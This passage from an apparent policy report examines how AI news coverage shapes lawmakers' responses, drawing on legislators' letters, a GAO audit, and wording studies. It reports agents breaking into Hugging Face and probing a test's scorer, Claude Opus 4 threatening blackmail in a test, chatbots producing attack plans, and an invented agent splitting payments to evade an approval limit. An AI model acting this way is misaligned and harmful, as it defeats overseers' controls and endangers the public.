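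Hawley also wrote that "just this week" three Anthropic researchers had publicly put the chance of AI killing all human beings within the next decade at more than 10%. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, traced his concern to posts on X. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic, had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and gave the estimate of more than 10%.

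Those numbers are personal judgements about future systems, informed by Hubinger's daily work on the problem. Nobody derived them from the Hugging Face incident, and Hawley can't use them to estimate how likely the next break-in is or to work out how to prevent one. They do help explain the timing of his letter, which is dated 9 September, two weeks after OpenAI published its findings but one day after Coxon's post. The Washington Examiner also linked the investigation to the warning. Hawley already had his own reasons to act, having investigated Meta's chatbots the year before and cosponsored the bill with Blumenthal.

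Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote separately on 10 September. He asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information needed to assess the safety of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

#### Company decisions and agents' intentions

The three letters whose questions are set out below described the agents in vivid terms, and then asked mostly about the companies.

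| Letter | Total questions | Questions about what the agents wanted or believed |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats to OpenAI | 23 | 12 (the agent's objective and why it had one) and 15 (whether any model tried to undermine OpenAI's control of future models) |
| House Democrats to Anthropic | 17 | 9 (the models' objectives) and 16 (whether they really believed the internet was simulated) |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI | 7 | None |

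The remaining questions cover timelines, monitoring, earlier warnings, undisclosed incidents, vulnerabilities, internal rules and who was told. Even question 12 concerns the company's conduct, because its sub-questions cover whether OpenAI had foreseen cheating and what instructions and scoring incentives it gave the models. According to Kapko, Hawley demanded internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind executives' decisions. He also asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The wording echoes the headlines, but the question is about people's legal liability.

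So the anthropomorphic coverage did not divert these legislators from corporate responsibility, though Emily Bender had feared in 2023 that such coverage would. This is probably partly because both companies had already admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the legislators could go straight to asking in their letters how the companies had let it happen.

### State action and the bills in Congress

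State officials went further than Congress. By early September, 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation, according to The Next Web. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI*. The suit was the first enforcement case over the attack. Whether harm was foreseeable depends on what the company knew and did, so the late-May sighting in OpenAI's report will probably matter more to the case than anything the agents wrote about their motives.

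In Washington, proposals multiplied but none advanced. On 9 September OpenAI itself asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill, with Casar as its House sponsor, that would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Sanders justified the bill by saying that company leaders admit the technology "is escaping their control". He was applying to AI as a whole a word that two months earlier had described agents leaving a test environment.

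Sanders also arranged a private Senate briefing for 16 September, where a researcher who had investigated the incident was due to speak. President Trump had complained in August that legislators wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", Rozen reported. Congress has apparently passed none of these proposals, and no committee appears to have held a public hearing devoted to the break-in by early December.

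### The watchdog's terrorism tests

The next hearings on AI risk will result more from a study that began before the break-in than from the break-in itself. On 18 November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, released a 61-page report on how people could misuse commercial AI. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had requested the report. She will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and she said one of her first hearings would be about AI risks and ways to improve safety.

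Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that GAO investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Two produced plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The GAO said the plans included targets, timing and methods.

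These results show whether a chatbot would produce such a plan for trained investigators, and how quickly. They do not show how often chatbots comply with dangerous requests, or how much a plan would add to what a determined attacker could work out without AI, which would require a comparison with people who had no chatbot. The tests used the models available in the spring, and OpenAI, for one, had since released a new one. Even so, the safeguards that all the companies advertise failed in all four cases, which is a poor result because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

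Hassan said that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that without action by Congress a major attack planned with AI was only a matter of time. The tests give reason to worry about such an attack but don't show that it is certain.

News coverage played little part in starting this episode. The GAO began its audit in December 2025, seven months before the agents reached Hugging Face, because a senator had asked for it. Reporters then covered her evidence and her plans together, much as they had when Blumenthal played the clone of his voice in 2023. The headlines were good because readers could tell that somebody had asked the platforms to plan attacks. In Mascaro's, a watchdog "gets platforms to plan" them, and CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* continues with "when asked to".

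CBS attached a preview image from its September video about the swarm of AI agents, which may encourage readers to treat the two stories as one, but they involve different problems. At Hugging Face, agents did something their developer had not asked for, and the remedies concern how companies isolate and monitor models during testing. In the GAO's tests, chatbots gave users what they requested, and the obvious remedy is for public products to refuse more often. That could worsen the problem described in the letter from Gillibrand's office, since Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to investigate the attack after American models refused its requests.

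## What studies of lawmakers have measured

A few political scientists have avoided the selection bias of case histories by studying large groups of legislators, including those who took no action. Three of their studies concern AI policy in the United States: an experiment with emails, a comparison of social media posts with newspaper articles, and a survey. None measured whether a news report makes a hearing or a bill more likely, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

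### An experiment with emails

In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, two political scientists now at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email every US state legislator, about 7,300 offices in all. They published the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). Each office received one of six emails at random. The emails had three kinds of content:

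- a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error, or the growing competition between the United States and China
- expert information, with a fact sheet
- background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

Each kind of email came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers measured engagement by counting the legislators who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar and attended it.

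Compared with the control, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 20 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 26 would have engaged with the expert information and 27 with the story. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, which surprised them because people in AI policy put so much weight on technical knowledge. Legislators also engaged as much with ethics as with competition, regardless of party.

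Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more than others. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that outside influence is strongest while an issue is new. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more.

The experiment tested emails from a think tank, and news stories could have a larger or smaller effect. Politicians have an added reason to respond to a story if they think voters have seen it. But the control email introduced an organisation and said little about AI, so part of the 34% may reflect interest that almost any message about AI would have attracted. The experiment is closer to what Harris and Raskin did in 2023, when they took vivid examples straight to people in Washington, than to news coverage.

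A person can click on a story without agreeing with it, and Schiff and Schiff did not measure whether their emails changed anyone's position on AI. In *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021), Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues reported that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

A Danish experiment came closer to testing the appeal of news, though on subjects other than AI. One month before the November 2021 local elections, Senninger and Seeberg emailed more than 6,000 candidates for their study *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*. They offered each candidate a short report on climate change or public schools in the candidate's region, which they randomly described as containing statistics, citizens' opinions, rival parties' positions or an account of media coverage.

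Candidates were least likely to click on media coverage. Of those offered statistics, 26.9% clicked, compared with 26.5% for public opinion, 24.4% for rival parties and 23.2% for media coverage. The gap between statistics and media coverage was small, at 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.7). Among sitting councillors, it was 10 points (28.9% against 18.9%).

This doesn't show that politicians ignore the news, because a report that counts newspaper articles is different from the articles themselves, and candidates may have felt they already knew what the papers were writing. Senninger and Seeberg also interviewed 18 of the candidates, and several said that the media's priorities did not reflect real problems but that they had to follow the media closely because of its possible effect on voters. News coverage can therefore influence politicians through their concern about constituents,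 even when they think the coverage is poor.

### Posts, newspaper articles and Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether Congress follows the public and the press on AI or leads them. The data, from January 2017 to December 2019, include 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention artificial intelligence. Schiff counted the tweets and articles by week and used keywords to identify those about innovation, ethics or international competition.

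One part of the analysis compared the three groups within the same week. The table shows how much one group's output changed when another's rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a weekly count normally varies. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Rise in attention by | Change in attention by | All AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
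| Public | Congress | 22.4%* | 20.2%* | 13.1% | 3.7% |
| *New York Times* | Congress | 13.1%* | 18.0%* | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Congress | *New York Times* | 8.5%* | 9.0%* | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Congress | Public | 2.4%* | 1.7%* | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Public | *New York Times* | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.3% | −2.0% |
| *New York Times* | Public | −0.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

The effects were small in absolute terms. The 22.4% increase is one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress, and the 13.1% increase is less than one. Schiff calculates these percentages from a baseline of 6.66 congressional tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years is about nine a week, so the true percentages may be somewhat lower.

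Figures from a single week also can't show whether Congress or the public led. They show only that the two counts rise and fall together, and the percentage in each direction depends heavily on how erratic the second count is. A couple of extra tweets is a large proportional change for Congress, while several hundred is a small one for the public, which is probably the main reason the link is 22.4% in one direction and 2.4% in the other.

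#### Whether one series predicts another

Schiff's better evidence comes from a vector autoregression, a method for testing whether one series helps to predict another later. Suppose someone wants to predict how much Congress will tweet about AI this week. Congress's own tweets over the previous two weeks are the obvious starting point. The method then adds the public's tweets and the newspaper's articles from those two weeks and checks whether the prediction improves. In simplified form, the equation for Congress is:

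C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N are the weekly counts for Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the current week. If the c terms differ reliably from zero, past public attention helps predict congressional attention even after accounting for the other two series. The model has similar equations for the public and the newspaper, and all three are estimated together.

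Public attention helped predict Congress's attention, accounting for 9 to 10% of its variation, but Congress's attention did not help predict the public's. The newspaper's effect on Congress was smaller and too uncertain to rule out zero. The link from the public to Congress was the strongest among the three groups.

This counts against the simple account in which legislators react to alarming newspaper reports. But public posts could predict senators' posts without causing them. Schiff's model did not include product launches, scandals or elections, any of which could have prompted posts from the public and, a week later, from a senator.

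The "public" in this study consists of people who used the hashtag #AI. Schiff says they were probably younger, more urban, better educated and more often male than Americans in general. Presumably many of them worked with the technology or sold it, and would have heard news about it before legislators did.

Some media influence may also be hidden in the public's posts. People on Twitter often share articles, and Van Aelst argues that the media connect politicians and the public by getting them to respond to each other on a few shared issues. The study measured only one newspaper, the *Times*, and no television. The *Times* had almost no effect on how much the public posted, so any hidden influence would have to come from other outlets.

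The results on AI ethics are the most relevant to stories about chatbots and children. Neither the public nor the newspaper had a statistically significant effect on Congress on this topic. But the newspaper's estimated effect was about as large for ethics as for AI overall, and members of Congress sent only 413 tweets about AI ethics in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real influence.

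The long-run trends also make the hashtag users an unlikely source of Congress's interest in ethics. The share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half. The share rose from about 70% to more than 90% in the newspaper, but only from 5 or 6% to 8% among the hashtag users. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups may each have helped to interest Congress in the subject, but the data can't separate their effects.

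#### State legislators and local news

State legislators seem to respond more to local media than to national outlets. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, summarises a study of 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 on all policy subjects. State legislators followed the concerns of their own constituents, especially committed partisans, and of members of Congress. Local media had a moderate influence, but national outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial influence.

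If that holds for AI, stories in national outlets may reach state legislators mainly through Congress or voters, and looking only at the *New York Times* would give a poor picture of what influences a legislator in Idaho.

### Where state legislators' positions on AI come from

After the think tank emails measured what legislators would open, a follow-up survey that began in December 2021 asked for their views on AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, published by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in January 2026, reports the answers of 129 legislators in 44 states, together with case studies of laws from 2019 to 2022. The survey had gone to 7,355 legislators, so only about 2% took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and no respondents came from California or Texas. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their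 colleagues, and some may have opened the think tank's emails shortly before the survey.

The two parties agreed on much. Overall, 96% of respondents wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating than to wait. The parties differed on questions that touched on their existing disagreements.

| Legislators who said that | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
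| The government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| The risks of self-driving cars outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| The risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

The sample has only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the smaller differences between them mean little. The gaps on policing and weapons are too wide to dismiss, and they suggest that many legislators base their position on AI on their existing views of the police, the armed forces and the size of government. Democrats and Republicans would therefore be inclined to draw different lessons from the same news story about facial recognition.

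#### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

The case studies have similar findings. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its supporters first argued that the tools could be racially biased. When opponents disputed this, the Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, focused on the software's secrecy instead. He removed the requirement to show that the tools were free of bias, and the bill passed unanimously.

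The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, played a central part in drafting the law. Its members stood to lose business if the tools led courts to release more people without bail. That interest explains the bill better than public alarm about algorithms does.

In Idaho, a story told by an advocate did help. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Chaney also asked the committee what things would be like in 2054, probably alluding to *Minority Report*, a film set in that year in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

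Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to tell job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review video interviews. It had support from both parties. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying on AI to choose whom to interview report applicants' race, and some Republicans voted against the proposal.

In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed a 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican support. Six academics testified for it, and only two witnesses opposed it.

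Jacobson and colleagues attribute these outcomes to how supporters defined the problem, how strict a remedy they chose, who took part and which existing policy area the bill resembled. They do not list news coverage as a factor. They worked mainly from votes, testimony and speeches, so they could have missed an article that gave someone the idea for a bill. They also studied only bills that passed, and news stories might more often prompt bills that fail.

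The survey came close to measuring the influence of the news directly when it asked legislators to rank seven sources, including "the media", by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. The article reports how the parties ranked companies, academics, the public and government bodies, but gives no figure for the media. It also omits the answers to a question about whether expert information, contacts or stories about AI's effects would help legislators most.

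It reports that both parties, on average, put academics second on ethical and social questions, and that Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), a dissertation that drew on the email experiment and the Twitter data, similarly concluded that the early American AI agenda "remains primarily expert-driven". This is compatible with the finding that public attention leads Congress's, because the public can make legislators talk about a subject more without affecting what they propose to do about it.

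### Statements and laws

Researchers disagree about how much the media influence politicians on any subject. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* reports that they had produced only 18 empirical studies of the question by the mid-2000s, but more than 30 between 2005 and 2015. *One concept, many interpretations* notes that some studies found a strong influence and others found none.

Walgrave and Van Aelst attribute much of this disagreement to what the researchers studied. The studies covered different countries, periods, issues and kinds of media. Some researchers counted what politicians said and others counted what they did, which matters because coverage should affect symbolic responses more than substantial ones.

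The AI studies measured only tweets and clicks on links, which fall at the symbolic end of this range. A tweet is about the smallest public response an official can make, and a click is not public at all. If coverage influences symbolic acts most, its effect should be easiest to find in these studies, yet *New York Times* coverage produced less than one additional congressional tweet a week. Its average effect on legislation was presumably smaller.

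An average can hide rare large effects. Schiff's count gives a gadget review the same weight as an exposé that alarms a committee. The Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules drew a letter from ten senators within five days, but one such week would hardly change a three-year average. The studies of lawmakers describe ordinary weeks, so their findings don't contradict the cases from 2023 to 2026, most of which began with exceptional weeks.

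### Nothing yet on the years since ChatGPT

All the data in these studies predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. No published study appears to have tested whether AI coverage in 2025 or 2026 led to bills or hearings. The closest recent work is *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, an April 2026 conference paper. It uses topic modelling, in which a computer groups texts by subject, to find the main themes in what presidents and Congress say about AI. This method can show what officials talk about, but not whether news coverage prompted it.

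Conditions have changed in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects these studies measured. Coverage of AI is far heavier than in 2019, and the public now has its own experience with chatbots, which should make politicians more anxious to respond. But legislators can try the systems themselves, and many have already sponsored bills. Jacobson and colleagues also think cooperation between the parties has become less likely since 2022, as industry lobbying has become better organised and the proposed remedies stricter. A news story probably has less influence on a legislator's opinion of AI now than in 2021, and is more likely to reach one who already has a bill to promote.

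## Anthropomorphic and technical descriptions compared

None of the studies of lawmakers tested whether the wording of a story changes what an official does about it. Word counts of news articles show that reporters often use mildly human terms for software but seldom use strong ones. In most experiments on members of the public, the choice of words made little difference to readers. These findings give limited support to the many critics of AI coverage who assume that reporters habitually write about software as if it had a mind, and that the wording matters.

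### How often reporters use human terms

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, collected 49 AI articles that the BBC, the *New York Times* and the technology site The Register published in May and June 2023. Three students labelled every sentence that made a claim as plain ("we trained the model"), ambiguous ("the model learnt") or explicitly human ("the model understands" or "knows"), and an academic settled their disagreements.

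Of the 49 articles, 43 (88%) contained at least one ambiguous or explicit sentence, but only 55 of the 756 claims (7.3%) were explicit, and three-quarters were plain. Critics and defenders of the press could both find support in these figures. The most useful figure is probably that 23 of the articles had at least one explicit sentence, because a reader may remember one vivid line and forget the rest. Researchers were more restrained in the abstracts of their own papers, where 2.9% of claims were explicit.

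In a larger study covering a longer period, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) examined 18,032 articles that 15 outlets on several continents published between 2022 and 2024. Only 1,631 were mainly about language models. Of those, 45.5% presented the technology as something that acts, and 8.8% described it as having explicitly mental abilities. None attributed emotions to it.

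Mental wording was more common than average in the *New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP, whose wording can also reach readers of other outlets that republish its stories. Only about 6% of sentences with a language model as their subject explicitly denied that it had mental abilities. Human terms did not always flatter the technology. Some writers repeated companies' claims and others used a familiar shorthand, but some called chatbots "bullshitters".

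Jo Mackiewicz, a researcher at Iowa State University, told News From The States that reporters paired AI with mental verbs less often than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Mackiewicz's team searched a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "needs", "learns" and "understands". Counting words has limits, because a program can need data in the same way that a car needs petrol.

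These averages are weak evidence about the few stories that reach officials. Both article samples also predate the blackmail headlines of 2025 and the "rogue" agents of 2026, and action verbs are harder to avoid when a program has broken into a company.

### Which risks the coverage stresses

Which risks the news covers is also a kind of framing. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to find AI harms in news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Their final set had 12,385 articles, 7,893 of them American, and they sorted the harms into seven types. The table gives the share of American articles that mentioned each of four of these types. An article could mention more than one.

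| Type of risk | All US outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

In stories labeled as discrimination, right-leaning outlets reported that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets reported the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Two senators who both say they are worried about AI bias may therefore have read about different problems and want different laws.

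Risks from people's relationships with AI, including over-reliance and unsafe use, got the least attention in the six countries, at 9.3% of articles. Yet in 2025 unsafe use by teenagers led to Senate hearings and state laws. A few lawsuits and one leaked document evidently did more to prompt these than a large volume of coverage would have.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a larger study by the same team, started from 42,853 articles in 27 countries. Societal risks ranked first, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. Existential risks ranked fifth even though the period included the 2023 extinction statement and Britain's summit. This is evidence against the complaint that extinction crowded other risks out of the news.

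Both studies missed many articles behind paywalls, and the larger one retrieved only 26% of the articles it looked for. The missing articles may include those from the newspapers that officials read most. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a separate analysis of two of these newspapers, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, found that they attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals.

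### Experiments on wording

#### Trust

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether describing a product in human terms makes people trust it more. The researchers invented 16 products, including a tutor, a legal adviser and a drone, and wrote two short pitches for each, one in human terms and one in plain terms. The 954 participants saw eight pairs of similar products, one pitched in each style, and chose which product they would trust more or which would serve its users better. If wording made no difference, participants would choose the product described in human terms about half the time.

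In the first round, participants chose products described as knowing or deciding things somewhat more often, in 54% to 64% of cases when they imagined using the product themselves. The researchers then used that kind of wording for different products, to check whether the products themselves explained the result. Across the study, participants did not prefer the human-like descriptions, and particular combinations of product and wording mattered more than the wording alone.

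#### Opinions about AI

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used texts closer to news. They edited published explainers about language models and about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films, into an anthropomorphic version and a plain one. Before and after reading one of these versions, 718 Americans answered questions about blame for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

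The researchers compared the two versions on 13 measures. The data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of them and were inconclusive on the other. This is stronger than failing to find an effect, because the researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and so can provide evidence of no difference.

Readers of the plain text about recommendation systems did not hold developers more responsible than readers of the human version did, even though the plain text made companies the subject, saying that they "use" the systems to influence what people buy. This is some evidence against the fear that human terms hide companies' responsibility.

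#### Blame for a particular event

Experiments about a single event have had more mixed results. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the program "made an error". The other stressed that a company had created it. The students rated the program's responsibility at 50 out of 100 in the first version and 49 in the second.

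A statistical model that adjusted for the students' experience with AI did find small effects. Students with little experience blamed the program more when the wording made it the actor, and the model estimated that this wording reduced blame on the company. But average blame on the company before this adjustment rose from 69 to 72 with that wording, so that estimate is fragile.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) found a clearer effect in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*. They told some participants that a human artist had used AI as a tool to make a picture, and others that an AI artist had made it. The second group gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the person who used it, as critics of human terms would expect, but they also gave more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. If the same happens with news stories, human terms might shift blame away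 from a careless user, as critics fear, but also shift it towards the developer, which is the opposite of what they fear.

These results may differ because the readers had different tasks. Hou and colleagues' readers finished a general explainer and then judged unrelated examples of harm, while Epstein and colleagues' readers judged the event they had just read about. Officials responding to an incident are more like the second group.

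#### No test on officials

Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on legislators or regulators. The participants were students and paid volunteers, and the research behind the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also drew its 8,255 participants from the public. Experiments are uncommon even in research on the public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI, and about one in eight used a survey experiment.

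Officials may respond differently from these readers because they have staff who can look up the original report and because a story may reach them as a summary of a summary. If Petersen and Almor are right that inexperience makes people more sensitive to wording, the wording of news stories would have influenced legislators more in early 2023 than it does now.

### Experiments on the message

An article's content has a clearer effect than its use of human terms. Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards these readers had a much less favorable view of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size.

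The same readers became less confident that testing can make AI safe. That result is less certain, because everyone answered different questions about this before and after reading, so some of the change could come from the questions. The readers also described a chatbot conversation in more human terms than before. Alarm may therefore lead people to use human terms, and human terms may also cause alarm.

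The message also mattered in other experiments. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an experiment in which Americans who read that AI meant social progress supported it more than those who read that it was a Pandora's box. Adding pictures, including menacing robots from films, made no difference.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) came closest to measuring an effect on policy. The study showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI and the environment. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. Reassuring stories can also change what people want from government, although discussion of media influence on AI policy usually concerns frightening ones.

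### One incident written two ways

An invented case shows what the choice of wording could do to an official's questions. Suppose that a school district uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and that the agent breaks some large bills into smaller payments that need no approval. A reporter could write:

> An AI agent tricked a school district by secretly splitting payments so that nobody could stop it. It decided that its deadline mattered more than the rules.

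Or the reporter could write:

> Over three weeks, a school district's payment software handled 400 bills above $10,000, its limit for paying without a person's approval. It split six of them, worth $150,000 in total, into smaller payments and sent those without approval. The district had told the software to pay every bill on time but not that splitting was forbidden. The developer had seen the same behaviour in 2% of its tests and mentioned it in the manual. All the bills were genuine.

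Each version makes some questions easier to ask than others:

| After the human version | After the technical version |
|---|---|
| Can anyone trust this machine? | Who set a limit that the software could avoid by splitting a bill? |
| What else is it hiding? | What else did the developer's tests find? |
| Should schools stop using AI agents? | How many other districts use the same settings? |
| How could anyone control it? | Should developers have to block split payments? |

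The questions on the right are easier to answer and to turn into a rule. In the anthropomorphic version, "tricked" and "secretly" also imply an attempt to deceive, when all that has been established is that the software avoided a limit.

But the technical version leaves the reader to work out that the software got around a control to finish its task, and that it may find another way if the district blocks split payments. An official who read only that version might order that one repair and consider the matter closed. A better opening would be "A school district's AI agent got around a spending limit to pay bills on time, in six of 400 cases." It is short, describes the behaviour as goal-directed, and gives a rate. In the next sentence, the reporter can explain who set the limit.

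An invented example can't show how real officials would respond. Legislators who had read about "rogue" agents in 2026 still asked OpenAI mostly about the company's decisions.

### The case against human terms

Emily Bender, the linguist who criticised CBS's Bengali story in 2023, has argued for years that describing AI in human terms hides the people responsible. Bender and Nanna Inie, who also worked together on the trust experiment, recommend rewriting sentences so that people perform the action. Glessmer (2026) summarises their advice with the example of changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT".

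Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the argument to legislation. A law that says AI "makes a decision" blurs the difference between a program's output and an official's choice to act on it. Brookings wants statutes to use "decide" only for people and institutions, and verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. For example, a law should say that a named contractor runs a face-matching program with a stated threshold, rather than that "AI verifies identity".

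Critics also object that human terms overstate what a system can do. Melanie Mitchell made this point about Senator Murphy's claim that ChatGPT had taught itself chemistry. Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* added that the exaggeration raises companies' value and helps them avoid blame for bias and other harm.

The argument about responsibility matters more now that companies have started to let AI systems act for hours or days. Someone chooses which accounts an agent can use, how long it runs and who watches it, and a story about what the agent "wanted" can leave out those choices.

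But the recommended rewrites aren't always accurate for agents. "The students used ChatGPT" is accurate because a student asked for each answer. "OpenAI's staff used agents to attack Hugging Face" would be false, because nobody at OpenAI chose that target. To describe the attack accurately, a reporter has to explain both that OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards and that the agents found their own way in.

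Brookings' list of verbs has a similar gap, since it suits software that sorts things but not software that sends emails or moves money. When an agent pays a bill without asking, someone has decided to let it make payments, but nobody has decided to make that one. The earlier decision is the one a law can regulate, and the law will have to describe what the agent may do afterwards.

The argument that anthropomorphic descriptions overstate AI's abilities has weakened most. In 2023, Vice described language models as engines for guessing the next word. That is still part of how they work, but a legislator who relied on this description in 2026 would not have expected about 700 agents to organise an attack through a message board.

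### The case for human terms

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking about machines as if they had goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An observer taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics, and one taking the design stance relies on knowledge of what the thing was built for. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and goals, and works out what such an agent would sensibly do next.

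A chess program is the classic example. A player predicts its next move by assuming that it is trying to win and looking for its strongest move, rather than by tracing the electricity in its chips. On Dennett's view, this way of talking is justified if it predicts well, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that the program enjoys winning.

Petersen and Almor describe anthropomorphism as a strategy people use for things they cannot otherwise predict. Non-specialists cannot otherwise predict what AI will do, and to a large extent neither can its developers. Someone told that an agent is trying hard to pass a test, and cannot pass it honestly, will immediately think that it might cheat. An explanation of how a model chooses its next token would not suggest that possibility.

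The intentional stance works better for the agents of 2026 than for the chatbots of 2023, because an agent pursues an assigned task through many steps. When a chatbot declared its love for a columnist, the declaration served no task, and treating the chatbot as if it were in love did not help predict what it would say in its next conversation.

Even with AI agents, anthropomorphic descriptions can mislead, because they prompt people to look for a goal without identifying which one. A company that relied on the early reports about the Hugging Face break-in might have guarded the test's answers, when the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

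Describing a model in human terms also suggests that it has a stable character. A person who would blackmail a colleague to keep a job probably wants to keep it in most situations. A reader who thought of Claude Opus 4 as a schemer would have expected its threats in Anthropic's test, but not its preference for ethical methods when it had other options.

A reasonable compromise is to judge each word by whether it helps readers predict what the system might do next. "Searched", "avoided" and "got around" help because they describe behaviour that someone can check. "Panicked", "betrayed" and "isn't afraid" add a feeling or a character that a record of the system's actions cannot establish, without improving the prediction.

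### How technical wording can mislead

A technical description can be precise and still mislead if it omits important details, as with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure and Snap's figure for bad chatbot replies.

Removing human terms also does not necessarily mean naming the developer. Language models "behave in ways" in Hou and colleagues' version with human terms and "exhibit patterns" in their plain version, but neither phrase mentions a company. Whether a sentence uses human terms is separate from whether it says who was responsible, though critics sometimes treat the two as one issue.

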